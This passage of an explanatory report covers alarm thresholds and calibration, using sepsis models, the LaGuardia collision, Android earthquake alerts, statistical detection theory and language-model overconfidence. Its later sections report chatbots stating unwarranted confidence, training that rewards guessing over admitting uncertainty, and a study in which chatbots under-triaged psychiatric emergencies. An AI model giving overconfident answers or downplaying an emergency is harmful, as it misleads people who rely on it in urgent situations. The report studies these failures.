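| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Tuned to each site | 60%, fixed in advance | 13–26% | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Trained on local patients | 82% | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | Not tuned | 62% | 14.5% | 2 hours |

The sensitivities don't show which hospital has the best results, because each team chose its own threshold. Mass General Brigham's figure comes from a low threshold of 9, which catches more cases but also flags more patients without sepsis. The lead times cover only the cases the model caught. They end when the patient met the definition of sepsis, and a doctor may already have been treating the infection by then.

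The new version does much better than the old one when measured against the doctors. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis as recognized when doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (used to judge the severity of sepsis). The model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, but at Oregon Health & Science University at least a quarter of the correct alerts gave essentially no lead. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order. It didn't fall when they kept only the scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but that is a weak test, because under this definition of sepsis they already stopped counting scores at one of those two orders.

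At Tufts, the model gave advance warning of 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, and a quarter of those warnings came 45 minutes or less before onset. Tuttle and colleagues write that in the other 399 cases the score was above the threshold at the time of onset. By that account, the model detected these cases but gave no lead time. Staff could still use such an alert if nobody had noticed the illness. None of these studies measured whether the second version saves lives.

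Tuttle and colleagues also examined the effect of muting alerts. When each prediction was judged separately, only 4 percent of alerts were real, or 24 false alerts for every true one. To spare staff from so many false alerts, hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. If a patient who will develop sepsis in the evening sets off a premature alert at noon, the mute can hide a later alert that would have come just in time, even though the model scored the evidence correctly.

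### The LaGuardia runway collision

A different kind of filter played a part in a collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York on the night of 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet landed and struck a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports 39 injured. The airport's ground-surveillance system, ASDE-X, shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are and should warn them of an impending collision, but it gave no alert. ASDE-X is conventional automation, not machine learning.

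The system had detected vehicles near the runway but could not tell them apart. The truck was leading a convoy whose vehicles were so close together that their positions kept merging and separating on the system. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, said this led to an "inability to create a track of high confidence", according to AVweb's *NTSB*. A track is a running estimate of an object's position and direction. Without a reliable track for the truck, the system could not predict that the truck's path would cross the jet's. FODNews quotes the same explanation from the NTSB's preliminary report of 23 April.

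Requiring a confident track before sounding an alarm is sensible, because a false alarm can make a pilot break off a safe landing. ShakeAlert's similar safeguards failed to stop a false earthquake alert in Nevada, and at LaGuardia the track requirement suppressed a warning of a real danger. Giving the system better evidence would probably have been safer than loosening the rule. The truck had no transponder, a device that broadcasts a vehicle's identity and position. With one, the system could have distinguished the truck from the vehicles behind it. The Federal Aviation Administration had recommended transponders for such vehicles in May 2025 but did not require them.

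It is unclear whether an alert would have prevented the collision. The cockpit recording ends at about the moment of impact. According to AVweb, the controller cleared the truck to cross 20 seconds before the end of the recording and first ordered it to stop at nine seconds, and the jet touched down at eight. An alert could have given the controller new information only in the 11 seconds between the clearance and the first order to stop, because by then the controller already knew of the danger.

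Other warnings did reach the truck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that red lights at the runway entrance, which tell crossing traffic to stop, were on until about three seconds before the collision. It also reports that a firefighter in the truck heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not know whom the controller meant until the controller repeated the order with the truck's name. According to Associated Press' *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026), Homendy said that investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have changed the outcome.

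Investigators have not yet named a probable cause. Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the accident, so in March 2027 at the earliest. In August 2026, CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cited a government source who said that two controllers had left early that night. The claim did not come from the NTSB. If investigators confirm it, staffing may have mattered more than the alarm's failure to sound, since one controller was handling both runway and ground traffic during another emergency.

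### Android's earthquake alerts in Türkiye

A system can also detect an event but fail to warn people because it badly underestimates the event's size. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in phones to detect shaking. Its servers combine the signals, estimate the earthquake's location and size, and send warnings to phones the waves have not yet reached. The method is mostly conventional signal processing. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and sent alerts in 98 countries. Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) says the system's measurements are about as good as those of standard seismometers.

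An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Türkiye before dawn on 6 February 2023, and one of magnitude 7.7 followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released tens of thousands of times more energy than the estimate implied.

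The estimated size of an earthquake determines how many people get the strongest warning, which sounds even on a phone set to "Do Not Disturb" and so can wake people at four in the morning. Google's system sent 469 of these warnings in Turkey when it should have sent 10 million, according to techyes' *Google's Android early warning system severely underestimated Turkey's lethal earthquakes*, which summarises the Science paper by Stogaitis and colleagues. An ordinary tally of detections would still count the earthquake as a hit. Medical triage calls this error under-triage, and a chatbot makes the same error when it advises a user who is having a stroke to rest.

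Google later changed the algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake, and this time it produced about 10 million strong warnings. The signals were the same both times, so the fault lay in how the system interpreted them. But the engineers already knew what the correct result was when they made the changes, so the rerun cannot show how the system will handle the next large earthquake.

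The system has since been tested in the same country by the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi in 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users, with a median warning time of 56 seconds before weak shaking. It also reports 90 percent true positives and a precision (positive predictive value) of 99 percent. These results are good by the developers' own measurements, but the earthquake released roughly 250 times less energy than the one in 2023. Warning times were also shorter near the source, where shaking is usually strongest.

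## Setting the alarm threshold when waiting has a cost

Someone has to choose the alarm threshold for each of these systems. With the same detector and evidence, a lower threshold usually means fewer misses but more false alarms, as with the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. Every case that set off an alarm before still does, and so do some cases with lower scores. Some of these added cases are real events and some are not, so lowering the threshold can't increase misses or reduce false alarms.

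A *receiver operating characteristic curve* shows the trade-off for one detector, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, sensitivity on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold. If the threshold is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, both rates are zero and the point is at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when every case sets off an alarm. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first, because most of the highest scores belong to real events, and then flattens as catching each further event brings more false alarms. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal. The AUROC in the sepsis studies is the area under this curve. Better evidence or a better model can raise the curve, which changing the threshold cannot do.

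Even a detector with ideal information faces this choice. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated a warning system that knows an earthquake's final size and location the moment it begins. The system still cannot be sure how hard the ground will shake at a given address, because shaking typically differs from the prediction by about a factor of two. For a user who suffers damage when the shaking exceeds 20 percent of the force of gravity, they found these results:

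| Probability of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

### The threshold that minimises cost

The best point on the curve depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability of an event, *C_fa* the cost of a false alarm, and *B* the harm that an alarm now would still prevent, minus the cost of responding. An alarm gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C_fa* with probability 1 − *p*. It therefore does more good than silence, on average, if

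pB > (1 − p)C_fa, or equivalently p > C_fa / (C_fa + B).

Pauker and Kassirer used this rule in medicine in 1975 to find the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version for machine learning. He points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, such as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

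On the hypothetical ward, an alarm before 02:30 prevents the patient's shock, and a later one only shortens it. Suppose preventing the shock does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, and shortening it does only 5 times as much. The monitor should then sound the alarm before 02:30 if the probability of bleeding is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. After 02:30, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17 percent. If the monitor estimates a 10 percent probability of bleeding, it should call the staff at 02:20 but not at 02:40.

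The threshold is higher at 02:40, even though the patient is in more danger, because the rule counts only the harm that an alarm can still prevent, while a false alarm takes up 15 minutes of staff time at any hour. Delay can also lower the threshold, because *B* grows if a patient gets sicker while treatment still works. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold changes with the patient's condition.

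Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points, which gives the wrong threshold. In an example from Minson and colleagues, an earthquake will jam a printer's presses and cause $1,000 of damage unless the printer first shuts them down, which costs $200 in lost work. A correct alarm saves $800, the avoided damage minus the cost of the shutdown, so the threshold is 200/(200 + 800), or 20 percent. If the printer forgets to subtract the $200 and counts the full $1,000 as savings, the threshold comes out at 17 percent, and the presses stop too often. The rule also requires *p* to be a trustworthy probability, which a detector's confidence score may not be.

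### Waiting for more evidence

The rule compares an alarm with silence, but a monitor can also wait, so a probability above the threshold is not always a reason to sound the alarm immediately. Suppose the probability of bleeding is 10 percent and *B* is 50 times the harm of a false alarm. In units of that harm, an alarm now gains 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 on average. Waiting for a perfect test would gain 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 if *B* were still 45 when the test finished, but only 0.5 if *B* had fallen to 5.

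Evidence usually arrives bit by bit. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, a rule for deciding after each observation whether to stop or collect more data. Suppose 60 percent of readings are abnormal when a patient is bleeding and 20 percent when the patient is not. An abnormal reading is three times as likely with a bleed as without one, and a normal reading is half as likely. A monitor using this test starts with a score of 1, triples it after each abnormal reading and halves it after each normal one. It calls the staff if the score reaches 100 or more, concludes that there is no bleed if the score falls to 1/20 or less, and otherwise waits for another reading.

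With these limits, at most 1 percent of patients without a bleed trigger a false alarm, and at most 5 percent of patients with one are missed. Five abnormal readings in a row are enough for an alarm, but most bleeding patients also have some normal readings, so an alarm takes about a dozen readings on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that this result holds exactly only when the observations are independent and follow the same distribution.

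A test that needs the fewest readings on average can still miss a deadline. With one reading a minute, the alarm comes after about 12 minutes on average, well within the ward's 30-minute window, but with one every five minutes it takes about an hour. The test also assumes that the patient is either bleeding from the first reading or will not bleed at all. If it cleared a patient at 22:00, it would stop there and miss bleeding that started at 02:00.

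*Quickest change detection* deals with events that start at an unknown time. E. S. Page published its best-known method, CUSUM, in 1954. CUSUM can use the same score, but the score never falls below 1 and there is no lower limit at which monitoring stops. Later evidence of an event therefore doesn't have to outweigh hours of normal readings. Chance alone will eventually push the score over the alarm limit, so the relevant measure of false alarms is the average time until one occurs. In 1971, Gary Lorden posed the problem as minimising the worst-case average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are rare. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits Moustakides (1986) with establishing that CUSUM is optimal.

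Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, ran CUSUM on simulated measurements whose average rose from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th measurement, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements late. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average evidence per reading after the change. In the ward example, that evidence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. With one reading a minute, the formula gives these delays:

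| Average time between false alarms for one patient | Same, for a ward of 20 patients | Average delay in detecting a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 7 days | 8 hours | 24 minutes |
| 10 weeks | 3.5 days | 30 minutes |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only six minutes to the delay. This would be an easy choice if the window lasted a day, but with a 30-minute window, the threshold in the bottom row would make many alarms late. Readings with twice as much evidence would halve every delay in the table, so a better sensor may help more than a different threshold. Real delays would probably be longer, because a patient's pulse at 02:01 is closely related to the pulse at 02:00 and adds little new evidence.

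### "Misses are worse, so set the threshold low"

Omnilert's argument that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome supports a low threshold only if four premises hold:

1. A miss does more harm than a false alarm.
2. A lower threshold turns some misses into alarms that prevent harm.
3. The extra false alarms cost less in total than the harm prevented.
4. People respond to each alarm as well as they did when alarms were rarer.

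Minson and colleagues argue that a miss must cost more than a false alarm wherever warnings are useful, because a precaution isn't worth taking if it costs more than the damage it prevents. The best threshold depends on how much more. If the damage costs only twice as much as the precaution, the best threshold is 50 percent. By their figures, a user in that position who acted whenever the chance of damage reached 5 percent would more than double the total cost of earthquakes. They doubt that earthquake alerts suit nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

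Implanted defibrillators are a strong test of the argument because an untreated event can kill within minutes. These devices are conventional automation. They monitor the heart and use rapid pacing or a shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors once thought low heart-rate thresholds and fast detection were necessary to prevent sudden death, even though these settings caused more needless shocks. The MADIT-RIT trial compared the usual settings with two alternatives in 1,500 patients. The usual settings started treatment at 170 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds. One alternative treated only rates of 200 or more, and the other waited 60 seconds at rates from 170 to 199.

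*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the higher threshold cut the rate of first inappropriate treatments by 79 percent and the death rate by 55 percent. Deaths also fell with the longer wait, but chance could explain that difference. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, the researchers suggested that fewer needless shocks meant less damage to the heart muscle, but cautioned that few patients had died. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating" and notes that the devices gave fewer correct treatments without worse outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop by themselves. A quick response to those rhythms prevented little or no harm, so the second premise fails even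 though the device had detected a real event.

False braking can also injure people. NHTSA is investigating automatic emergency braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Its summary lists 347 reported incidents, including 24 crashes, 13 incidents with injuries and one fatal incident, although the same form records zero deaths. The reports don't prove that false braking caused each crash, and NHTSA (2026) was still asking Daimler for information in April. We can't tell from these reports whether the threshold is too low without knowing how many collisions the same brakes prevented.

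The fourth premise fails when frequent alarms exhaust staff or lead them to ignore the system. At a threshold of 2 percent, a patient who only just sets off the alarm has a 1 in 51 chance of bleeding. Among such patients, the ward would spend 12.5 hours on false alarms for each real bleed. Suppose a low threshold catches 90 of 100 bleeds, but tired staff act on only 60 percent of alarms and so treat 54 patients. If a higher threshold caught only 75 bleeds but staff acted on 90 percent of alarms, they would treat about 68. The simple rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that each alarm has no effect on the next.

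Low thresholds make the most sense when the response costs little and is easy to reverse. Minson and colleagues consider someone who responds to an earthquake alert by getting under a desk, assuming that damage costs 100 times as much as this precaution. Alerting at a 50 percent chance of damaging shaking would cut that person's total costs by 28 percent. Alerting at a 5 percent chance would cut them by 80 percent, even though 79 percent of the alerts would be false. The cost rule would set the threshold lower still, at 1 percent. False alerts might also serve as drills.

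A low threshold also saves time when an event looks small at first. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated warnings for the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye with EPIC, a conventional algorithm. EPIC tends to underestimate large earthquakes because it uses only the first four seconds of data. With the alert threshold set at weak or light shaking, people in areas of strong to severe shaking would have had up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning. Waiting for a higher estimate would probably have shortened that warning.

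This is a good argument for a low threshold for getting under a desk, but not for every response. Doctors already vary the threshold with the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for suspected lung cancer. A school could do the same with a picture that may show a gun. If catching a gun does 1,000 times as much good as an unnecessary review does harm, the threshold for a review is about 0.1 percent. If it does only 10 times as much good as sending armed officers to a false alarm does harm, the threshold for sending them is about 9 percent.

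### Who sets the costs?

These ratios are value judgements, and the people who make them often don't bear the consequences. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for the patient's values by weighting the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose that treatment harms 2 percent of patients and prevents harm in 20 percent of those with the disease. The threshold for treating is then a 10 percent chance of disease if the patient minds both harms equally, and 30 percent if the patient minds the harm of treatment three times as much.

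On a ward, the alarm threshold also affects other patients. A patient who might be bleeding may think that preventing shock is worth 500 needless awakenings, which gives a threshold of 0.2 percent. The ward manager also has to consider the nurse's absence from other beds, and may choose 2 percent. Neither is mistaken, because a false alarm does more harm to the ward as a whole than to that patient.

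Early braking can protect a car's passengers from a crash ahead but put the people behind at risk of one. In 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because their camera software was too sensitive to objects ahead, according to The Brake Report. Consumer Reports (2026) counts 376 reports, including four injuries and four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind. Drivers behind bear this risk without having chosen the car, as its buyer did, or the sensitivity, which the manufacturer set.

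Students are the likely victims of both a missed gunman and a needless armed response, but they may still disagree with the police and with one another about the threshold. A police department may count a false alarm mainly as lost officer time, while a student like Taki Allen at Kenwood will count the fear and the risk of a shooting. A student who expects to be searched has reason to want a higher threshold for calling armed officers than a classmate who doesn't.

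## Overconfidence and calibration

The cost rule gives the right alarm threshold only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate. On the hypothetical ward, the alarm sounds when the probability of bleeding is above 2 percent. Suppose the monitor shows 1 percent for a group of patients, but 5 percent of them are bleeding. The alarm then doesn't sound when it should, even though the hospital chose the right threshold. The monitor is overconfident because it gives each of these patients a 99 percent chance of not bleeding, when only 95 percent of them are not bleeding.

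A system is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

### Measuring calibration

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar ones. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on. If bin *m* holds *n_m* answers with average confidence *conf_m*, and a share *acc_m* of them is correct, then

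ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over all bins.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Average confidence minus accuracy is positive when a system is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident.

The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. Let *p_i* be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *o_i* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

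Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for stating a probability *p* is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

The table compares three invented systems that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
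|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.12 |

A system that is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 70 percent confidence in every answer, but this doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. An equally accurate, calibrated system that gives those answers lower confidence has a better Brier score. A hospital that wants staff to check doubtful answers needs a system that is calibrated and can also separate likely errors from likely correct answers.

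### Errors that look like overconfidence

A system can be inaccurate without being overconfident. If a monitor is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence, it is a poor monitor, but the staff know how far to trust it. One that is right 95 percent of the time but reports 99.9 percent confidence is much more accurate, yet badly overconfident, because it is wrong 50 times as often as its reported confidence implies.

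A calibrated system can also miss events if its alarm threshold is too high. If the ward monitor correctly estimates a 10 percent chance of bleeding but the hospital has set the alarm at 50 percent, the alarm does not sound. The hospital can fix this by lowering the threshold, without changing the model. But if the monitor estimates 1 percent when the true chance is 10 percent, the hospital should correct the probabilities, because a new threshold chosen to suit these patients may be wrong for others.

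A confident tone is harder to assess because it implies certainty without giving a number. "Go to hospital now" sounds certain, and the tone is justified if such advice is nearly always right. But a chatbot may word an answer firmly even when its internal probabilities are evenly split. Testing for overconfidence in tone means collecting many similarly worded answers and counting how many are correct.

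### How an average can hide the urgent cases

Suppose that a model examines 10,000 cases, 100 of them urgent, and states 95 percent confidence in every answer.

| Cases | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 9,460 | 95.6% | −0.6 points |
| Urgent | 100 | 40 | 40% | +55 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 0 |

The model is wrong on more than half of urgent cases, and its confidence on them is 55 percentage points too high. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, is still zero, which would indicate perfect calibration. Routine cases are 99 times as common, so slight underconfidence on them cancels out the overconfidence on urgent cases.

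Better bins would barely help, because urgent cases make up only 1 percent of all cases and would add just 0.55 points to the ECE even in a bin of their own. The overall Brier score isn't much more sensitive. Correcting the model's confidence to 40 percent on urgent cases and 95.6 percent on routine ones would improve the overall score only from 0.0475 to 0.0444, although the score on urgent cases alone would improve from 0.54 to 0.24.

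The remedy is to compute calibration separately for urgent cases, which requires someone to label those cases and a large enough sample of them. With 100 urgent cases, a measured accuracy of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a gap of 55 points is clear. With only five, a tester could not distinguish a gap of that size from a modest one.

### Where overconfidence comes from

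Unfamiliar inputs are one cause of overconfidence. Most classifiers divide 100 percent probability among the categories they were trained on, with no category for inputs unlike the training data. For example, a monitor trained only on adults may treat a pulse of 140 as a strong sign of bleeding. That pulse can be normal in a baby, so on a children's ward the monitor would show high probabilities of bleeding for healthy babies.

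Rare events cause problems even when they resemble the training data, because the model has few examples to learn from and errors on them hardly affect its average score in training. If engineers then adjust the model's confidence to fit a large sample of ordinary cases, they can produce the pattern in the table above.

Training can also reward certainty. The usual penalty for a classifier is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. This penalty keeps falling as *p* rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, so training continues to raise the model's confidence on examples it already gets right. Its confidence often stays high on new cases, where it makes more mistakes. Developers also reward language models for guessing if they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right then scores higher on average than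 "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points.

Many developers also train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that raters prefer confident, coherent answers, which would push models to sound confident whether or not their answers are right. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

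### Does compression make models overconfident?

*Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 bits (16 possible values) instead of 16 bits (65,536 values). *Pruning* compresses it by removing some of the numbers or whole parts of the network. Chigullapally and colleagues assert in their urgent-computing catalogue that compression damages calibration, and recent measurements support this for some models but not others.

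The clearest support comes from *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which tested language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. It measured a model's confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. The smaller model was already overconfident at 16 bits, before any compression, with an average confidence of 68 percent and an accuracy of 49 percent. Compressing it to 4 bits lowered its accuracy but not its confidence.

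| Model | Precision | ECE, options in one order | ECE, average of four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16 bits | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 billion | 4 bits | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| 1.7 billion | 16 bits | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 bits | 0.284 | 0.086 |

The last column shows a partial remedy, which is to ask the model each question four times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. If the model's choice depends on the order, the average confidence falls. With this check, the 4-bit models were better calibrated than the 16-bit models without it. But it takes four runs instead of one, which may use up the time that compression saved.

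Quantisation did much less harm in other tests. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared five mostly larger language models at 4, 8 and 16 bits on five datasets. They used a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, so that no bin depends on only a few. Calibration generally changed little. It stayed the same or got worse in the two Qwen models and tended to improve in Mistral-7B. Confidence was usually slightly lower at 4 bits than at 16. When Llama-2-7B lost 14 percent of its accuracy at detecting toxic comments, its confidence fell by 13 percent, roughly as much as a well-calibrated model's should.

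Results for models that match images with text are just as mixed. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantisation often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data and worsened it in models trained on noisier web data. Quantising the part that handles text raised the calibration error by 98 percent, while quantising only the part that handles images was generally safer.

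Quantisation can also preserve how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and after quantisation. Like the sepsis studies, it used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Across four subjects, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 after quantisation, and the subjects ranked in the same order. This result comes from only one model, whose confidence was a weak guide to correctness at either precision.

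The evidence on pruning is less direct. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that some pruned language models stopped answering "unknown" to questions that called for it and picked stereotyped answers instead. This suggests that the models lost appropriate doubt, but the experiment measured bias, not calibration. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) describes a model that kept 71 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions after compression and retraining, although it gave the same answer to 97 out of 100 questions. When its accuracy was averaged equally across questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no, it scored 52.6 percent, barely above the 50 percent it would get by always giving the same answer. A model that sorts emergency calls and failed this way could rate nearly every call as routine and still have respectable overall accuracy. If it were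 right 71 percent of the time and reported 71 percent confidence in every answer, it would also look well calibrated overall.

The catalogue's claim is therefore too general. Quantising to 4 bits clearly made the two smallest models more overconfident, which matters because devices near a sensor often run small models. For larger models, the effect depends on the model and the task, so the practical response is to test the compressed version itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) kept average error rates below a chosen 10 percent limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits by setting the confidence cut-off separately for each precision. A cut-off chosen for the original model might not have worked after compression. Engineers can also preserve more of a model's uncertainty when they compress it. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection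 for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that the amount preserved depends partly on the sample texts engineers use to set up the quantisation, and that the best sample differs from task to task.

### Longer reasoning and shorter deadlines

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This takes time, which developers can limit by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) the model writes. Longer reasoning could improve calibration by giving the model a chance to find its mistakes, but it could also worsen calibration if the model settles on a wrong answer early and uses the remaining tokens to justify it.

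In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that longer reasoning worsened calibration. They gave models statements from United Nations climate reports and asked them to supply the confidence ratings, from "low" to "very high", that scientists had assigned. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. It matched the scientists' ratings on 88 percent of statements when it could search for evidence, compared with 45 percent at its best reasoning budget without search. But the task measures how well a model judges scientists' confidence, and a model could overrate the evidence for climate claims while being realistic about its own answers.

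Hiremath and Hiremath asked Llama-3.1-8B for its confidence in its answers to 47 trick questions, with reasoning budgets of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. They argue that too much reasoning causes overconfidence, but their expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.104 at 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048, so by this measure the model was best calibrated with the largest budget. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. The two results cannot both be right for the same answers, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes calibration better or worse.

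A time-critical system may have to answer before it finishes reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) stopped seven reasoning models at fixed limits and obtained answers from the unfinished text. When a 1,500-token limit interrupted the reasoning, passing the text to a separate answering model called Jev gave an accuracy 8.6 points higher than forcing an answer. Accuracy therefore depends on how the answer is obtained after the interruption, as well as on the time allowed. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether the models would have become less confident when stopped early.

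A deadline makes a well-calibrated model overconfident if it lowers the model's accuracy but not its stated confidence. Suppose a model always states 80 percent confidence, but is right 80 percent of the time when it finishes its reasoning and 60 percent when the deadline cuts it off. It would appear perfectly calibrated in a test without time limits, but its confidence would be 20 percentage points too high whenever it was cut off. Testers should therefore impose the real deadline. They should also record how many tokens the model uses, because *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) warns that a requested cap controls the length of reasoning less directly than it seems to.

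### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A large test of triage by chatbots shows that stated confidence can mean little. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 fictional psychiatric cases with the help of a language model. The cases covered 28 combinations of illness and risk, such as depression with danger to dependants. Each combination had one case at every level of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care. A psychiatrist checked every case, and 50 clinicians independently rated the cases' urgency.

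Another language model rewrote each case as a message from the patient or someone close to them, including all the facts needed to judge its urgency. Fifteen chatbots from eight companies, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, then had to choose one of the four levels for each message, explain the choice and rate their confidence as low, medium, high or unknown. Of the 1,680 trials, 1,674 gave a usable answer.

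The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent. The plausible range is wide (1.8 to 15.9 percent) because the same cases and chatbots recur throughout the data. In all 23 misses, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Seven chatbots missed no emergencies, while Qwen3-235B missed eight and Llama 4 Maverick missed six. Among cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots missed 35 of 430, or 8.1 percent.

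In most of the misses, the chatbots described a patient's severe decline accurately but gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar warning sign, such as a suicide plan. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed a patient with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Llama 4 Maverick recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours for a man with hallucinations who had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife.

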